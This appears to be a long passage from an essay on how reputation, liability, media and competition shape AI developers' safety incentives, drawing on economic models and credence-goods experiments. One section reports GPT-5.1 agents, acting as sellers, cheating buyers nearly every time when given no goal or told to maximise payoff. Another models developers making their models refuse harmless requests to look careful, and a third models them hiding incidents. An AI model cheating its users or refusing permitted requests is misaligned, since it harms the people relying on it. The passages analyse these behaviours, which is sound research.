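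### Faults that surface after the model is gone

In Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's theory, buyers only ever receive news about the product now on sale. In reality a fault may surface after its model has been replaced. Suppose Halden replaces its model three times a year on average, and hidden faults surface at a rate of one a year. If both events are equally likely at any moment, the chance that a fault surfaces before the replacement arrives is

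1/(1 + 3) = 25%.

If a developer replaces its model at random times, three times a year on average, a fault that takes about a month on average to surface has a 12/(12 + 3) = 80% chance of surfacing before the model is replaced. For a fault that takes a year on average, the chance is 1/(1 + 3) = 25%. With five replacements a year, as at OpenAI and Anthropic, these chances fall to 71% and 17%. If releases instead came exactly every four months, the chances would be 98% and 28%. Whether releases are random or regular, most slow faults surface only after the model has been replaced.

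With a 50% chance of detection and a 20% loss of margin, reputation deterred Halden from any skimping that saved less than about $3.2 billion. If customers ignored every fault that surfaced after its model's replacement, that threshold would fall to about $800 million, still far more than the $60 million that going first was worth. In the less favourable case, with a 2% chance of detection and a 5% loss, the same change would lower the threshold from $32 million to $8 million.

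The developer can also influence which event comes first. If Halden's own engineers find the fault, they can rush out a replacement before anyone else notices. OpenAI normally promises at least six months' notice before it withdraws a widely available model, but allows itself to move faster if safety requires it. Quick withdrawal is good for customers and shouldn't be discouraged, but it also lets a company skimp on testing, watch for trouble and withdraw a faulty model before others find the fault.

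Old flagships stay available for about a year, so some customers will still be using the faulty model when the fault is discovered. Once the model is retired, the fault becomes harder to confirm. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models for comparative studies, although it has promised to preserve the models themselves. According to Releasebot, Google will automatically send requests for Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December 2026, so a customer who tried to reproduce a fault in Argon after that would be testing a different model.

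### When "that was the old model" works as an excuse

A fault discovered late can still hurt the developer if customers blame the company. In 1988 the economist Birger Wernerfelt compared putting an established brand name on a new product to posting a bond. If the new product turns out badly, buyers also think less of the old one, so a firm that knows its new product is poor has a reason to sell it under another name. Luís Cabral's 2000 theory assumes that a firm's products share an underlying quality, so each product's performance changes what buyers expect of the others. Almost all the flagships in the table carry the name GPT, Claude or Gemini, so a fault in one can reduce sales of its successor.

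How much a fault costs Halden depends on whether customers think the practices that produced it are still in place. If they believe that Halden overhauls its safety practices once every four years on average, a fault that surfaces at a rate of one a year has a 1/(1 + 0.25) = 80% chance of surfacing while those practices are still in use, and the limit on deterrence is about $2.6 billion instead of $3.2 billion. If they believe that Halden overhauls its practices as often as its models, three times a year, the chance is 25% again and the limit is $800 million. Replacing models quickly therefore weakens deterrence much less if customers expect the company's practices to change slowly.

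Developers encourage customers to expect improvement. OpenAI's and Anthropic's retirement notices both describe replacement models as "safer and more capable". Some customers also see models that share a name as quite different products. OpenAI (2026) says it withdrew GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, then restored it after some paying users said they preferred it. People who notice such differences may readily accept that the next model doesn't share a fault found in the last one.

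It is sometimes right to discount a fault in a model that has since been replaced. If the fault came from a training method the company has abandoned, it is weak evidence about the current model. Replacing the model is a weaker excuse if the developer built the new one from the old one, or if the same fault has appeared before. It should be no excuse at all if the scandal is about a decision, such as overruling the testers, and the people who made that decision are still in charge. But outsiders usually see the failure and not the decision behind it, so a company that skimped on safety can often present its choice as a technical fault.

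Turnover can also make the excuse harder to repeat. Suppose faults surface in 10% of a careful developer's models and 30% of a careless one's. A customer who starts out 50% confident that a developer is careful will be 56% confident after one model without a fault and 78% after five. A company that releases five models a year builds that record in a fifth of the time it takes a company that releases one, as long as faults surface quickly and customers count them across models.

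### Customers with short memories

Customers may forget a seller's older behavior. In a 2014 article, Qingmin Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz study buyers who see only a seller's last few actions. A seller that would rather cheat behaves well until its visible record is clean and buyers trust it, then exploits their trust, and behaves well again until the cheating is no longer visible. Buyers know this can happen, but they can't tell such a seller from one that is always honest if their recent records look the same.

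If a company releases five flagship models a year, a record of its last two covers about five months. An old scandal may remain online, but it is not part of that record if customers choose by comparing only the latest models.

If Halden's customers punished a scandal for only two release cycles, then even with the favourable assumptions of a 50% chance of detection and a 20% loss, reputation would deter skimping only if it saved less than about $190 million. That would still be enough to make Halden wait the six weeks its testers want. If customers also excused every fault found after the model was replaced, the limit would be about $48 million, and Halden would release the model now.

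## Models of AI supply chains, shared blame and honest disclosure

So far, Halden has sold its model directly to the people who might punish it, and outsiders who traced a fault have blamed only Halden. But many people use frontier models inside other companies' products, and a scandal at one developer can make people distrust all developers. Even a developer under full reputational pressure may put its effort into looking careful rather than making its models safer.

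### When another company takes the blame

Tsoy models one developer that supplies a language model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it in a customer-service chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers and the developer's does not. The developer still has a reason to invest in safety, because agencies will pay more for a model that causes them less trouble. The companies act in this order:

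1. The developer decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each agency bargains with the developer over an access fee.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add for its own chatbot.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell.

An agency's cost of serving a customer, including the cost of accidents, is

*a* + *b*/*n*^β,

where *n* is the amount of safety training data behind the chatbot, *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the avoidable cost of accidents before any extra training (*n* = 1), and β determines how quickly more data reduces that cost. Data from both companies counts towards *n*, but the developer's counts for less because it is less specific to the agency's work. Suppose *a* is $6, *b* is $2 and β is 0.5. The agency's cost is then $8 at *n* = 1, $7 at *n* = 4 and $6.50 at *n* = 16, so each further saving is smaller and takes far more data.

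Bargaining gives the developer only part of what its safety work is worth. Suppose Halden supplies ten agencies for fixed fees and can bargain for half of any gain. Training that saves each agency $1 million is worth $10 million in total, but it raises Halden's fees by only $5 million, so Halden won't do it if it costs $6 million. The agencies would pay for it together, but each bargains alone, and only after Halden has decided how much training to do. Tsoy finds that if the agencies do some safety training of their own, the developer always invests less than would maximize the industry's joint profit. If they do none, it may invest too little or too much.

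Competing agencies, by contrast, generally invest more than would maximize industry profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, and taking those customers benefits the agency but not the industry. With five agencies whose services are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), the formulas imply that each agency values a cost saving 2.3 times as much as the industry does. The extra safety may still be worthwhile, because industry profit leaves out harm to customers. More competition doesn't always increase safety, however, because each additional agency reduces the others' sales and therefore the return on their own training.

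The public may blame the developer as well as the agency, contrary to Tsoy's main assumption. In an extension of the model, Tsoy finds that moving part of the existing accident costs from the agencies to the developer changes only the developer's fees, which rise to cover its share. The amount of safety training stays the same. Training increases only if blaming the developer adds to the total penalty and better training can avoid most of the added cost.

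These results depend on the agencies knowing, before they agree on a fee, how much safety training the developer did. They can probably learn how often a chatbot gives bad advice, but its resistance to a skilled attacker is a credence quality, which they can't judge even after using it, so they have little reason to pay extra for it. Developers that withhold their safety cases from business customers therefore make it harder to charge for safety.

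Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become predictably less frequent as training data grows. The model therefore gives no reason to expect access fees to pay for protection against the worst accidents.

### Pressure on the wrong company

If customers hold only the visible seller responsible, the developer may do less to improve safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds this effect in an economic model of legal safety standards. In it, a developer builds a general AI model, a specialist adapts it for a particular use, and the two share the revenue. Each pays for its own improvements to safety and performance.

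In the simplest example, the developer raises safety to 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25, so the finished product reaches 0.5. If the law then requires the specialist's product to reach at least 0.4, safety falls to 0.4, even though the product already exceeded that minimum. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.4 whatever it starts with, so the developer stops investing in safety and the specialist does only the minimum. Any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety in the same way in this example.

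Minimums for both companies can work much better. If the developer has to reach 0.5 and the finished product has to reach 1, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they would without any rule. Each was willing to invest more if the other did too, but neither could rely on the other's promise.

Laufer and colleagues prove that at least one weak rule backfires whenever costs rise with the square of investment and both companies would invest in safety and performance without a rule. In their simulations, letting the companies bargain over how to split the revenue didn't prevent the backfiring. The result depends on the developer moving first and on the contract covering only revenue, not safety.

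Public opinion could have a similar effect if customers and journalists expected a modest standard from the company whose name is on the product and ignored the developer behind it. But in Tsoy's model, a weak minimum for the agencies changes nothing, and a strict one increases safety training unless it makes using the AI model unprofitable. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' choice of cost function and their omission of competition between specialists. Neither paper measures which assumptions are closer to the real AI market, so weak pressure on sellers might do harm or have no effect.

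Pressure can also be misdirected, falling mainly on the best-known developers. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024) assume in *Safety vs. Performance* that the public and regulators punish an established company for safety violations they would overlook in a newcomer. Each company chooses what share of its training examples to label with the safest answer rather than the most useful one. The established company has to use more of the safest answers, which makes its model less useful.

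A newcomer can therefore match the established company's performance with less data. Even if the established company had unlimited data, the newcomer would need only a finite amount. This advantage shrinks quickly as the two companies' safety standards converge. With settings based on real language models, halving the gap between the standards multiplies the data the newcomer needs by about 8, or by about 15 once the gap is already small.

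Jagadeesan and colleagues are mainly interested in competition, which benefits from easier entry. But easier entry is a problem for deterrence, because the more closely the public watches Halden, the more easily a less careful rival can take its customers. The result holds only if making a model safer makes it less useful. Tsoy assumes the opposite, that more safety data never makes a model less useful. Both could be right about different kinds of safety work. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests may make it somewhat less useful, whereas six more weeks of testing would mainly delay its release.

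### When outsiders blame the whole industry

A hospital that can't find out whose model broke into its records may still conclude that AI is dangerous. Collective reputation can therefore deter unsafe releases without anyone tracing the harm to a particular company, but it also spreads the punishment to companies that did nothing wrong.

In the earlier example, releasing early raised the chance of a break-in by 12 percentage points, and outsiders discovered half of all break-ins, so the chance of a scandal about AI in general rises by 6 points. Suppose such a scandal costs the industry $4 billion, which five developers bear equally. Releasing early then costs the industry $240 million in expected losses, but Halden's share is only $48 million. Going first is worth $60 million to Halden, so it releases early, and its four rivals bear the other $192 million in expected losses.

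In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) expects this kind of free-riding to push care in the AI industry well below the efficient level. Trout, who works for a company that sells AI insurance, proposes compulsory insurance as a remedy. The argument assumes that customers and regulators punish the industry as a whole, and that no developer can make its rivals take care.

Trout also describes a problem that would remain even if every developer wanted only to do good. If each developer decides alone whether a model is safe to release, the most optimistic one determines whether it gets released. Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a certain dangerous model to be safe. If their errors are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one releases it. Reputational concerns would do little to stop a developer that believes its model is safe.

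A shared reputation can also keep a group behaving badly. Tirole (1993), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, models people such as officials or suppliers who meet a new trading partner in each period. The partner sees only part of each person's record. Some members of the group are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest are opportunists who cheat when they benefit from it. If the group has a good name, partners trust anyone without a known offence, so members have a reason to keep their records clean. But partners distrust everyone in a group with a bad name, even people with clean records. The opportunists then gain little from honesty, so they cheat, which justifies the distrust.

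Tirole shows that a single wave of cheating can permanently move a group from the good state to the bad one. The people who cheated have damaged their records, so they have less to lose by cheating again. Newcomers have done nothing wrong, but partners can't distinguish them from old cheats who were never caught. The newcomers therefore face the same distrust and start cheating too, so the cheating continues after the original cheats have left. In Tirole's example, a brief crackdown has no lasting effect because trust returns only after a long enough period without cheating.

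An AI scandal could similarly make careful testing less profitable for developers that had no part in it. But Tirole's trap requires outsiders to know a little about individual members, enough to give each member a reason to behave well but not enough to make the group's reputation irrelevant. Frontier developers are few and famous, so customers probably know more about each one's record than a foreign trader knows about a particular customs officer's. That makes the trap less likely for faults that customers can see. For hidden faults, customers may have to rely mostly on their opinion of AI companies in general.

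Tirole also applies the theory to a car manufacturer, whose buyers don't know which workers built their car. The manufacturer can dismiss a careless worker to protect its name, but no one can remove a careless developer from the AI industry.

The American nuclear industry came closer to having such a power. Trout describes how plant operators realized after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 that they were "hostages of each other". They set up an institute that inspects plants and grades their operators, and it is backed by a federal regulator that can revoke licences. Their example shows that competitors can police one another, but not that AI developers would. The operators acted only after an accident, and Trout acknowledges that no comparable AI accident had occurred by the time of writing, so there is no direct evidence of how a shared reputation affects precautions against rare,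 severe events.

The aftermath of Three Mile Island also shows that a shared reputation can encourage secrecy. When the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to come out. Trout reports that the two sides then abruptly settled, under pressure from other plant owners who wanted to avoid more bad publicity.

### When looking careful gets in the way of being careful

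Even an honest company can harm its customers by protecting its reputation. Ely and Välimäki (2003), in *Bad Reputation*, show that an honest mechanic's wish to look honest can destroy all the value of the business. In their model, every car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, and only the mechanic can tell which. An honest mechanic wants to do the right repair, while a dishonest one replaces every engine. Each motorist comes once and knows which repairs the mechanic did in the past, but not which ones the cars needed.

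Suppose half of all cars need a new engine, and motorists think there is a 20% chance that the mechanic is dishonest. If the mechanic replaces one engine, the motorists' suspicion rises to 33%, even if the car needed a new one. A single tune-up reduces their suspicion to zero, because a dishonest mechanic never does one.

Now suppose motorists go elsewhere once their suspicion reaches 30%. At 20% suspicion, an honest mechanic who replaces the next engine will lose all future business, so one who cares enough about the future will give every car a tune-up. Motorists can predict this, so they expect a tune-up from an honest mechanic and a new engine from a dishonest one, whatever the car needs. If a wrong repair harms them more than a right one helps, they stay away at 20% too.

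The mechanic now has to keep suspicion below 20%. At 12%, one more engine replacement would raise it to 21%, so an honest mechanic again does only tune-ups, and motorists again stay away. Repeating this reasoning shows that motorists stay away even when their suspicion is slight. Wolitzky (2024) calls the mechanic's kind of response "pandering" in the lecture *Reputation in Markets*.

The market collapses because customers see what the mechanic did but not what the car needed, and because no customer has a reason to take a risk so that later customers can learn. Ely and Välimäki find that these losses can be avoided if all parties have long-run objectives. For example, a taxi company with a hundred cars might accept a few doubtful repairs to learn whether a mechanic is honest.

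*Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory*, a follow-up to the mechanic game, shows that reputation never becomes useful when customers see only a fixed number of recent periods. The market still collapses if that number is large, and it avoids collapse with a small number only because customers learn too little to change their decisions. Judging AI developers by their last two models might similarly remove both the temptation to pander and most of the value of having a record.

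By analogy, a careful AI developer might refuse harmless requests. A chemistry teacher and a poisoner can ask the same question about a toxic gas, and a published screenshot of the answer won't show who asked. If reckless developers' models answer everything, each refusal is evidence that a developer is careful, so the careful developer's model refuses the teacher too. The analogy is imperfect because the teacher notices the refusal at once and can try another model, whereas the motorist can't tell that the tune-up was the wrong repair. Lost sales should therefore limit unnecessary refusals more than they limit unnecessary tune-ups.

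Hiding incidents seems a more serious risk, because customers don't notice when an incident goes unreported. A developer that monitors its models closely will find more incidents than one that hardly looks. If customers treat each report as a sign of carelessness, the careful developer looks worse and can protect its reputation by reporting or monitoring less. Either response would leave other developers unaware of faults that their own models may share.

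Developers also have reasons to disclose incidents. If customers knew that every developer has incidents, they might distrust one that never reported any. A developer that hides an incident also risks a worse scandal if an employee reveals it. The mechanic can't choose whether to disclose, because motorists see every repair. Ely and Välimäki's theory therefore identifies a danger for AI developers, but it can't show how often they hide incidents.

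### Whether journalists can supply the missing information

Journalists could help if they told customers which developers were careful. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models this with two populations, developers and users. Developers make either safe or unsafe products. Users can adopt every product, adopt none, or follow the advice of one of two news outlets. One outlet investigates and charges for its advice, which is right 90% of the time in the main example. The other outlet's advice is free and no more accurate than a coin toss.

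A developer gains 0.4 when a user adopts its product, but making the product safe costs the developer 0.1 whether or not anyone adopts it. A user who adopts gains 0.4 if the product is safe and loses 0.8 if it is unsafe. When the good outlet's advice costs 0.1, the average payoffs are as follows.

| What the user does | Safe product: user | Safe product: developer | Unsafe product: user | Unsafe product: developer |
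|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts nothing | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Adopts everything | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| Follows the free outlet | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Follows the paid outlet | 0.26 | 0.26 | −0.18 | 0.04 |

Users and developers tend to copy whichever strategies earn more. A developer does better with a safe product only if enough users follow the paid outlet, since the others treat safe and unsafe products alike. If *f* is the share of users who follow it and *q* is how often it is right, safety pays when

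*f* × (2*q* − 1) × 0.4 > 0.1.

If the paid outlet is right 90% of the time, safety is worthwhile only if more than 31% of users follow it. If the outlet were right only 60% of the time, safety wouldn't be worthwhile even if every user followed it.

With these payoffs, users benefit from paying for the news only when between about 41% and 82% of developers are safe. Below that range they do better to avoid AI altogether, and above it they do better to trust every developer. Once the share of safe developers passes the upper limit, users stop paying for news, unsafe developers take advantage of them, and the news becomes valuable again. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues find repeated cycles of this kind.

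In the model, the market ended with only unsafe products and no users in 38.6% of the more than one million starting mixtures of strategies tested. In a separate simulation, where users and developers occasionally tried a strategy at random, safe development recovered even from that state. In the main example, cooperation broke down when the news cost users more than about 0.35 or safety cost developers more than about 0.25.

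The mechanism works only if the paid outlet can tell careful developers from careless ones, usually before anyone is harmed. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues open with an example anyone could judge, in which Google's AI search feature recommended glue to keep cheese on a pizza. A reporter would find it much harder to establish whether Halden skipped six weeks of testing, unless someone inside the company talked.

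The outlet's mistakes are also random, so they don't consistently favour some developers over others. Real outlets may be biased for or against AI. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues leave for later work both this bias and users who follow several outlets. Their model also covers only harm to a product's users, who pay for news to protect themselves, and not harm to third parties, such as the hospital break-in.

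## Laboratory experiments on goods whose quality buyers cannot judge

Formal models of reputation differ in their conclusions because their assumptions differ about what buyers learn and what sellers earn. In a laboratory, economists can set these conditions. They pay volunteers to act as buyers and sellers and randomly assign them to different rules, so a consistent difference in cheating must come from the rules rather than the participants.

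### One round of the game

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter designed a game in 2011 that several later studies reuse. Each buyer has a problem that is equally likely to be major or minor, and only the seller can tell which it is. An expensive treatment costs the seller 6 points and solves either problem, while a cheap one costs 2 points and solves only a minor problem. A solved problem is worth 10 points to the buyer. Sellers post a price for each treatment before buyers decide whether to trade, and anyone who doesn't trade gets 1.6 points.

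A seller can cheat by giving too little treatment (undertreatment), giving more than the buyer needs (overtreatment), or giving the cheap treatment and billing for the expensive one (overcharging). The table shows what each choice pays when the seller posts prices of 6 and 8, the most popular pair in the basic version of the game.

| Problem | What the seller does | Seller earns | Buyer earns |
|---|---|---|---|
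| Major | Expensive treatment, charges 8 (honest) | 2 | 2 |
| Major | Cheap treatment, charges 8 (undertreatment) | 6 | −8 |
| Minor | Cheap treatment, charges 6 (honest) | 4 | 4 |
| Minor | Cheap treatment, charges 8 (overcharging) | 6 | 2 |
| Minor | Expensive treatment, charges 8 (overtreatment) | 2 | 2 |

Undertreated buyers know at once that something went wrong, but buyers who pay 8 and have their problem solved can't tell whether the seller was honest, overcharged them or overtreated them. An unsafe AI release that causes no harm resembles overcharging more than undertreatment, because the customer gets a working product and never learns what the developer left out.

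At these prices, honest trade gives each side 3 points on average. A seller who always gives the cheap treatment and charges 8 earns 6 points, and the buyer loses 3 on average. If everyone is selfish and expects others to be selfish, buyers do not trade.

### What recognising the seller changed

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter recruited 936 students, who played 16 rounds in groups of four sellers and four buyers and earned about €14 each. There were 16 versions of the game, made by switching four features on or off:

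- Liability: the seller has to solve the problem, so undertreatment is impossible.
- Verifiability: the seller can charge only for the treatment given, so overcharging is impossible.
- Reputation: buyers recognise sellers and can look up their own past dealings with each one, but not other buyers' dealings.
- Competition: buyers see all four sellers' prices and choose among them. Otherwise the computer pairs buyers and sellers at random.

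The table shows the results for the eight versions without verifiability. The last column is the share of possible gains from trade that players achieved.

| Version | Buyers who traded | Undertreatment | Overcharging | Gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability, anonymous sellers | 45% | 53% | 88% | 18% |
| No liability, recognisable sellers | 63% | 56% | 62% | 27% |
| No liability, competing anonymous sellers | 73% | 73% | 79% | 13% |
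| No liability, competing recognisable sellers | 85% | 64% | 62% | 14% |
| Liability, anonymous sellers | 82% | none | 75% | 84% |
| Liability, recognisable sellers | 76% | none | 70% | 72% |
| Liability, competing anonymous sellers | 99% | none | 70% | 92% |
| Liability, competing recognisable sellers | 98% | none | 66% | 96% |

Without liability or competition, letting buyers recognise sellers increased trade and reduced overcharging, but it didn't reduce undertreatment, which did buyers the most harm. Buyers earned 0.75 points a round, less than the 1.6 they would have got by not trading. Sellers' earnings rose from 2.69 to 3.21 points. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that the chance to build a reputation may have made buyers too trusting. When sellers were liable, recognising them made no significant difference to trade or overcharging.

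Surprisingly, recognition reduced overcharging, which buyers couldn't detect in any single case, but not undertreatment, which they noticed immediately. The reason may be that a low bill is a cheaper way for sellers to look honest than proper treatment. At prices of 6 and 8, an honest bill for a minor problem costs the seller 2 points, while proper treatment of a major problem costs 4.

The reputation premium in this game is also small. An honest seller earns 3 points from a customer, only 1.4 more than from having no customer. With random pairing, a seller meets each buyer about four times in 16 rounds. Undertreating a buyer saves the seller 4 points. Even if that buyer never came back, the seller would expect to lose more than this only during the first four rounds. Halden's future margins were worth more than 500 times what it stood to gain by releasing early. The experiment is therefore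 weak evidence that reputation would fail for a company with so much more to lose, provided that customers found out what it had done.

Liability had by far the largest effect, raising the share of possible gains achieved from 18% to 84% when sellers were anonymous. But the experiment's software enforced liability perfectly by removing sellers' option to undertreat. The threat of a lawsuit that might come years later and might fail would deter a company less.

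When sellers were anonymous, verifiability alone had almost no effect, and undertreatment stood at 60%. When buyers could also recognise sellers and choose among them, undertreatment fell to 36% and the gains achieved rose from 16% to 46%. So reputation may work better when buyers can see what a seller did, even if they can't judge whether it was necessary. An AI developer's customers would be in a similar position if they could see which tests it had run but couldn't judge which ones the model needed.

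In the basic version, 27% of sellers gave every customer the right treatment in all 16 rounds. These sellers were anonymous, so reputation can't explain their honesty, and some companies may likewise be careful for other reasons. When sellers were anonymous and not liable, buyers also punished them collectively. Buyers traded 57% of the time in the round after receiving adequate treatment and 32% of the time after being undertreated, even though their next seller was usually a different person.

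### When buyers always discover cheating

Reputation has a larger effect with experience goods, whose quality buyers learn after the purchase. *Competition fosters trust* (Huck, Lünser and Tyran, 2012) found that letting buyers recognise sellers quadrupled efficiency, but only to a third of the maximum. Giving buyers every seller's complete record had no further effect. When buyers could choose among sellers and had a little information about them, the trust problem almost disappeared.

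Dulleck and colleagues think detection may explain why reputation had less effect in their game than in experiments with experience goods. Buyers of experience goods always discover cheating, but in the Dulleck game a buyer with a minor problem can't tell whether the seller would have skimped on a major one. The experiments differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of detection.

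*Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets* (Mimra, Rasch and Waibel, 2013) suggests that gratitude explains part of the difference. In the usual experience-goods game, a seller earns something whenever a buyer chooses to trust them, and may provide good quality in return. Sellers with many customers then cheat less often than sellers with few. But when sellers received the basic payment whether or not anyone chose them, those with many customers cheated more often. A large company is less likely than a student to feel grateful to each customer, so these experiments may overstate how much reputation improves the behavior of businesses.

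### How price cuts can replace trust

Competition helped in *Competition fosters trust*, but it can do harm when sellers are free to cut prices. In *Pricing and Trust*, Huck, Ruchala and Tyran (2007) had 288 people trade an experience good for 30 rounds, and every buyer could see every seller's record. When competing sellers set their own prices, they charged an average of 47 points, and 80% of the goods sold were of high quality. When the experimenters fixed the price at 55, 94% were. Low prices made buyers careless because a bad purchase cost them little. With fixed prices, sellers could attract buyers only through their records.

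The effect was larger with credence goods. Mimra and colleagues used the game of major and minor problems, with 256 participants in the main experiment. Buyers could recognise and choose sellers in every version. Some groups of sellers set their own prices, while others had to charge 4 and 8 for the first nine rounds. Some buyers saw only their own past dealings, while others saw everyone's. The table shows how often sellers undertreated major problems in those nine rounds.

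| Prices | Buyers saw their own dealings | Buyers saw everyone's dealings |
|---|---|---|
| Set by sellers | 58% | 63% |
| Fixed at 4 and 8 | 31% | 24% |

Fixed prices roughly halved undertreatment. Neither difference between private and public records was statistically significant. The version published in 2016 also reports much more fraud under price competition. In the Dulleck experiment, competing anonymous sellers undertreated 61% of major problems over the same nine rounds. Even a complete public record therefore seems to have done little to reduce undertreatment when sellers set their own prices.

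Sellers who cheated won buyers back with lower prices. Their average price for the expensive treatment was 7.30 points before they first undertreated someone and 6.04 afterwards, and buyers returned to them more often than under fixed prices. Buyers paid between 5 and 5.50 points on average, less than the 6 points it cost to provide the expensive treatment. In this experiment, competition for customers eliminated the reputation premium, as Kranton had worried it would.

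The size of the premium may matter less than whether sellers can win buyers back by cutting prices. In a further test, Mimra and colleagues fixed prices at 3 and 7, which reduced an honest seller's profit per customer from 2 points to 1, but undertreatment didn't rise significantly. A frontier developer could respond to a scandal by making its next model cheap or free. This would work less well with customers who choose mainly on capability, or who fear they would lose far more from the next failure than they saved.

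The experiments offer less support for the mechanic theory, in which honest sellers give the wrong treatment to protect their reputations. Mimra and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment by Brit Grosskopf and Rajiv Sarin in which customers could see what experts had done for others. The chance to build a reputation increased the experts' earnings even when theory predicted it would reduce them.

### AI systems as sellers and buyers

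Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, had copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play every role in the Dulleck game. They ran 15 markets of 16 rounds for each set of conditions. The table shows how often competing sellers undertreated major problems when there was neither liability nor verifiability, alongside results for the 2011 students.

| Seller | Anonymous | Recognisable |
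|---|---|---|
| Human students | 73% | 64% |
| AI given no goal | almost 100% | 87% |
| AI told to maximise its own payoff | 100% | 100% |
| AI told to care only about fairness | 2% | 5% |
| AI told to maximise the joint payoff | 6% | 3% |

Letting buyers recognise sellers changed the rate of undertreatment by AI sellers by at most 13 percentage points, while changing the sellers' instructions shifted it by more than 90. The results for overcharging were contradictory. Among AI sellers given no goal, recognition slightly reduced the overcharging they planned across all possible customers, but raised overcharging from 62% to 100% in the trades that took place. Erlei and Meub tested liability only in single-round games, where it led every AI buyer to enter the market.

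These sellers' choices are weak evidence of how the people who run AI companies behave. The AI buyers' choices may be more relevant, because businesses could let AI agents choose their suppliers, including suppliers of AI models. Once prices were low enough, the buyers in the experiment kept trading even with sellers that cheated them. If newer models buy the same way, delegating purchases to them would weaken the punishment that reputation depends on. However, GPT-5.1 is more than a year old, and better instructions might make an AI buyer pay more attention to sellers' records.

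In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025), human buyers played one round with sellers that were either people or copies of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet told to maximise the seller's payoff. Without liability or verifiability, buyers were warier of AI sellers; 66% approached a human seller, but only 44% to 50% approached an AI one. With liability, 77% to 78% traded, whether the seller was a person or an AI.

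Erlei then let human sellers hand their decisions to the AI and choose its goal. When buyers could see the chosen goal, 80% of them traded, compared with 66% when it was hidden. The share of sellers who chose an AI that served only the seller fell from 53% to 11%, and players achieved 74% of the maximum possible income instead of 52%. Sellers played only one round, so they had no past record and no future sales to protect, and the difference therefore came from information about their aims. But the experimenters guaranteed that this information was true, and customers have no such guarantee when a developer promises to put safety first.

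### From a small repair to an AI release

The stakes in these games were a few euros, and the sellers were mostly students with no established business to lose. Players in the repeated games also knew which round was the last, which, according to Klein and Leffler's theory, encourages cheating. These features probably make reputation look weaker than it would be for an AI developer.

Other features probably make reputation look stronger. Buyers learned immediately whether the treatment had worked, and half of them had a problem that the cheap treatment couldn't solve. But a dangerous weakness in an AI model might affect one customer in a million and come to light a year later. The victim was also always the buyer, who could respond by staying away, and never a third party like the hospital in the Halden example.

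The product never changed either, so buyers didn't have to decide whether an old fault was evidence about a new version. A test closer to AI releases would let sellers replace their product every few rounds, reveal some faults only after the replacement, and make a bystander bear part of the loss. Comparing recognisable with anonymous sellers under those rules would show whether buyers still punish a seller for a product it no longer sells.

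## Field studies of repair shops, restaurants, credit raters and auditors

Unlike the students who played sellers in the laboratory, garage owners have a business to lose, and many of their customers come back, so car repair should be a good place to study the effects of reputation. But the two best-known studies of garages seem to conflict on whether the prospect of repeat business changes how mechanics behave.

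### Why two studies of garages disagree

Schneider (2012), in *Agency Problems and Reputation in Expert Services*, sent researchers posing as motorists to garages with a test car. In each matched pair of visits, the motorist seemed to be a one-time customer on one visit and someone who might bring the garage more work on the other. Undertreatment and overtreatment were both widespread, and the prospect of repeat business did not significantly improve the service. The experiment could have missed a small effect, but that prospect clearly did not make mechanics reliable.

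In *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, Hubbard (2001) found the opposite in another part of the same trade. California requires most drivers to pass an exhaust test every two years, and private garages do the testing. A garage has a reason to fail cars, because it can usually sell the repair as well. Yet private inspectors failed only about 20% of cars, while state officials who tested similar cars at the roadside failed about 40%.

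To find out why, Hubbard examined 7,519 inspections from 1992 at 29 garages in Fresno and matched about a third of the cars to their 1990 tests. Drivers whose cars had passed in 1990 had a 70% chance of choosing the same garage again, compared with 54% for drivers whose cars had failed. Both figures are somewhat too high because they leave out drivers who went to a garage outside the group of 29. Failing one more car a month cost a garage about $98 a month in inspection revenue and $47 in profit, which is roughly what Hubbard thinks a garage would earn by repairing one more car.

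Drivers needed very little evidence to change their minds. Hubbard finds that they behaved as if they initially thought a garage's failure rate could be anything from 0% to 60%, and then learned the results of two inspections. On those assumptions, two passes lower a driver's expected chance of failing from 30% to 22%, and two failures raise it to 45%. Two results are informative because failures are common. By contrast, in the earlier AI example, six months without a serious incident raised a buyer's confidence in the developer only from 50% to 53%.

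Hubbard argues that inspectors cared so much about return business because drivers were suspicious even of the garages they chose and could easily go elsewhere. But both should also be true of ordinary repairs, so they can't explain why Schneider's mechanics did no better for a repeat customer. A more likely explanation is that drivers know at once whether their car passed inspection, but don't know whether a part they paid to replace would have lasted. A mechanic who honestly leaves the old part in place therefore gets little credit.

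Sellers may also treat customers better when they seem well informed, even if buyer and seller will never meet again. In *The Economics of Credence Goods – a Survey of Recent Lab and Field Experiments* (2017), Kerschbamer and Sutter describe 348 undercover taxi rides in Athens. Drivers overcharged 23% of the passengers who spoke English and 6% of those who spoke Greek. The survey attributes the gap mainly to foreigners knowing less about the tariff, though drivers may have been more willing to cheat foreigners.

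### When customers reward the wrong thing

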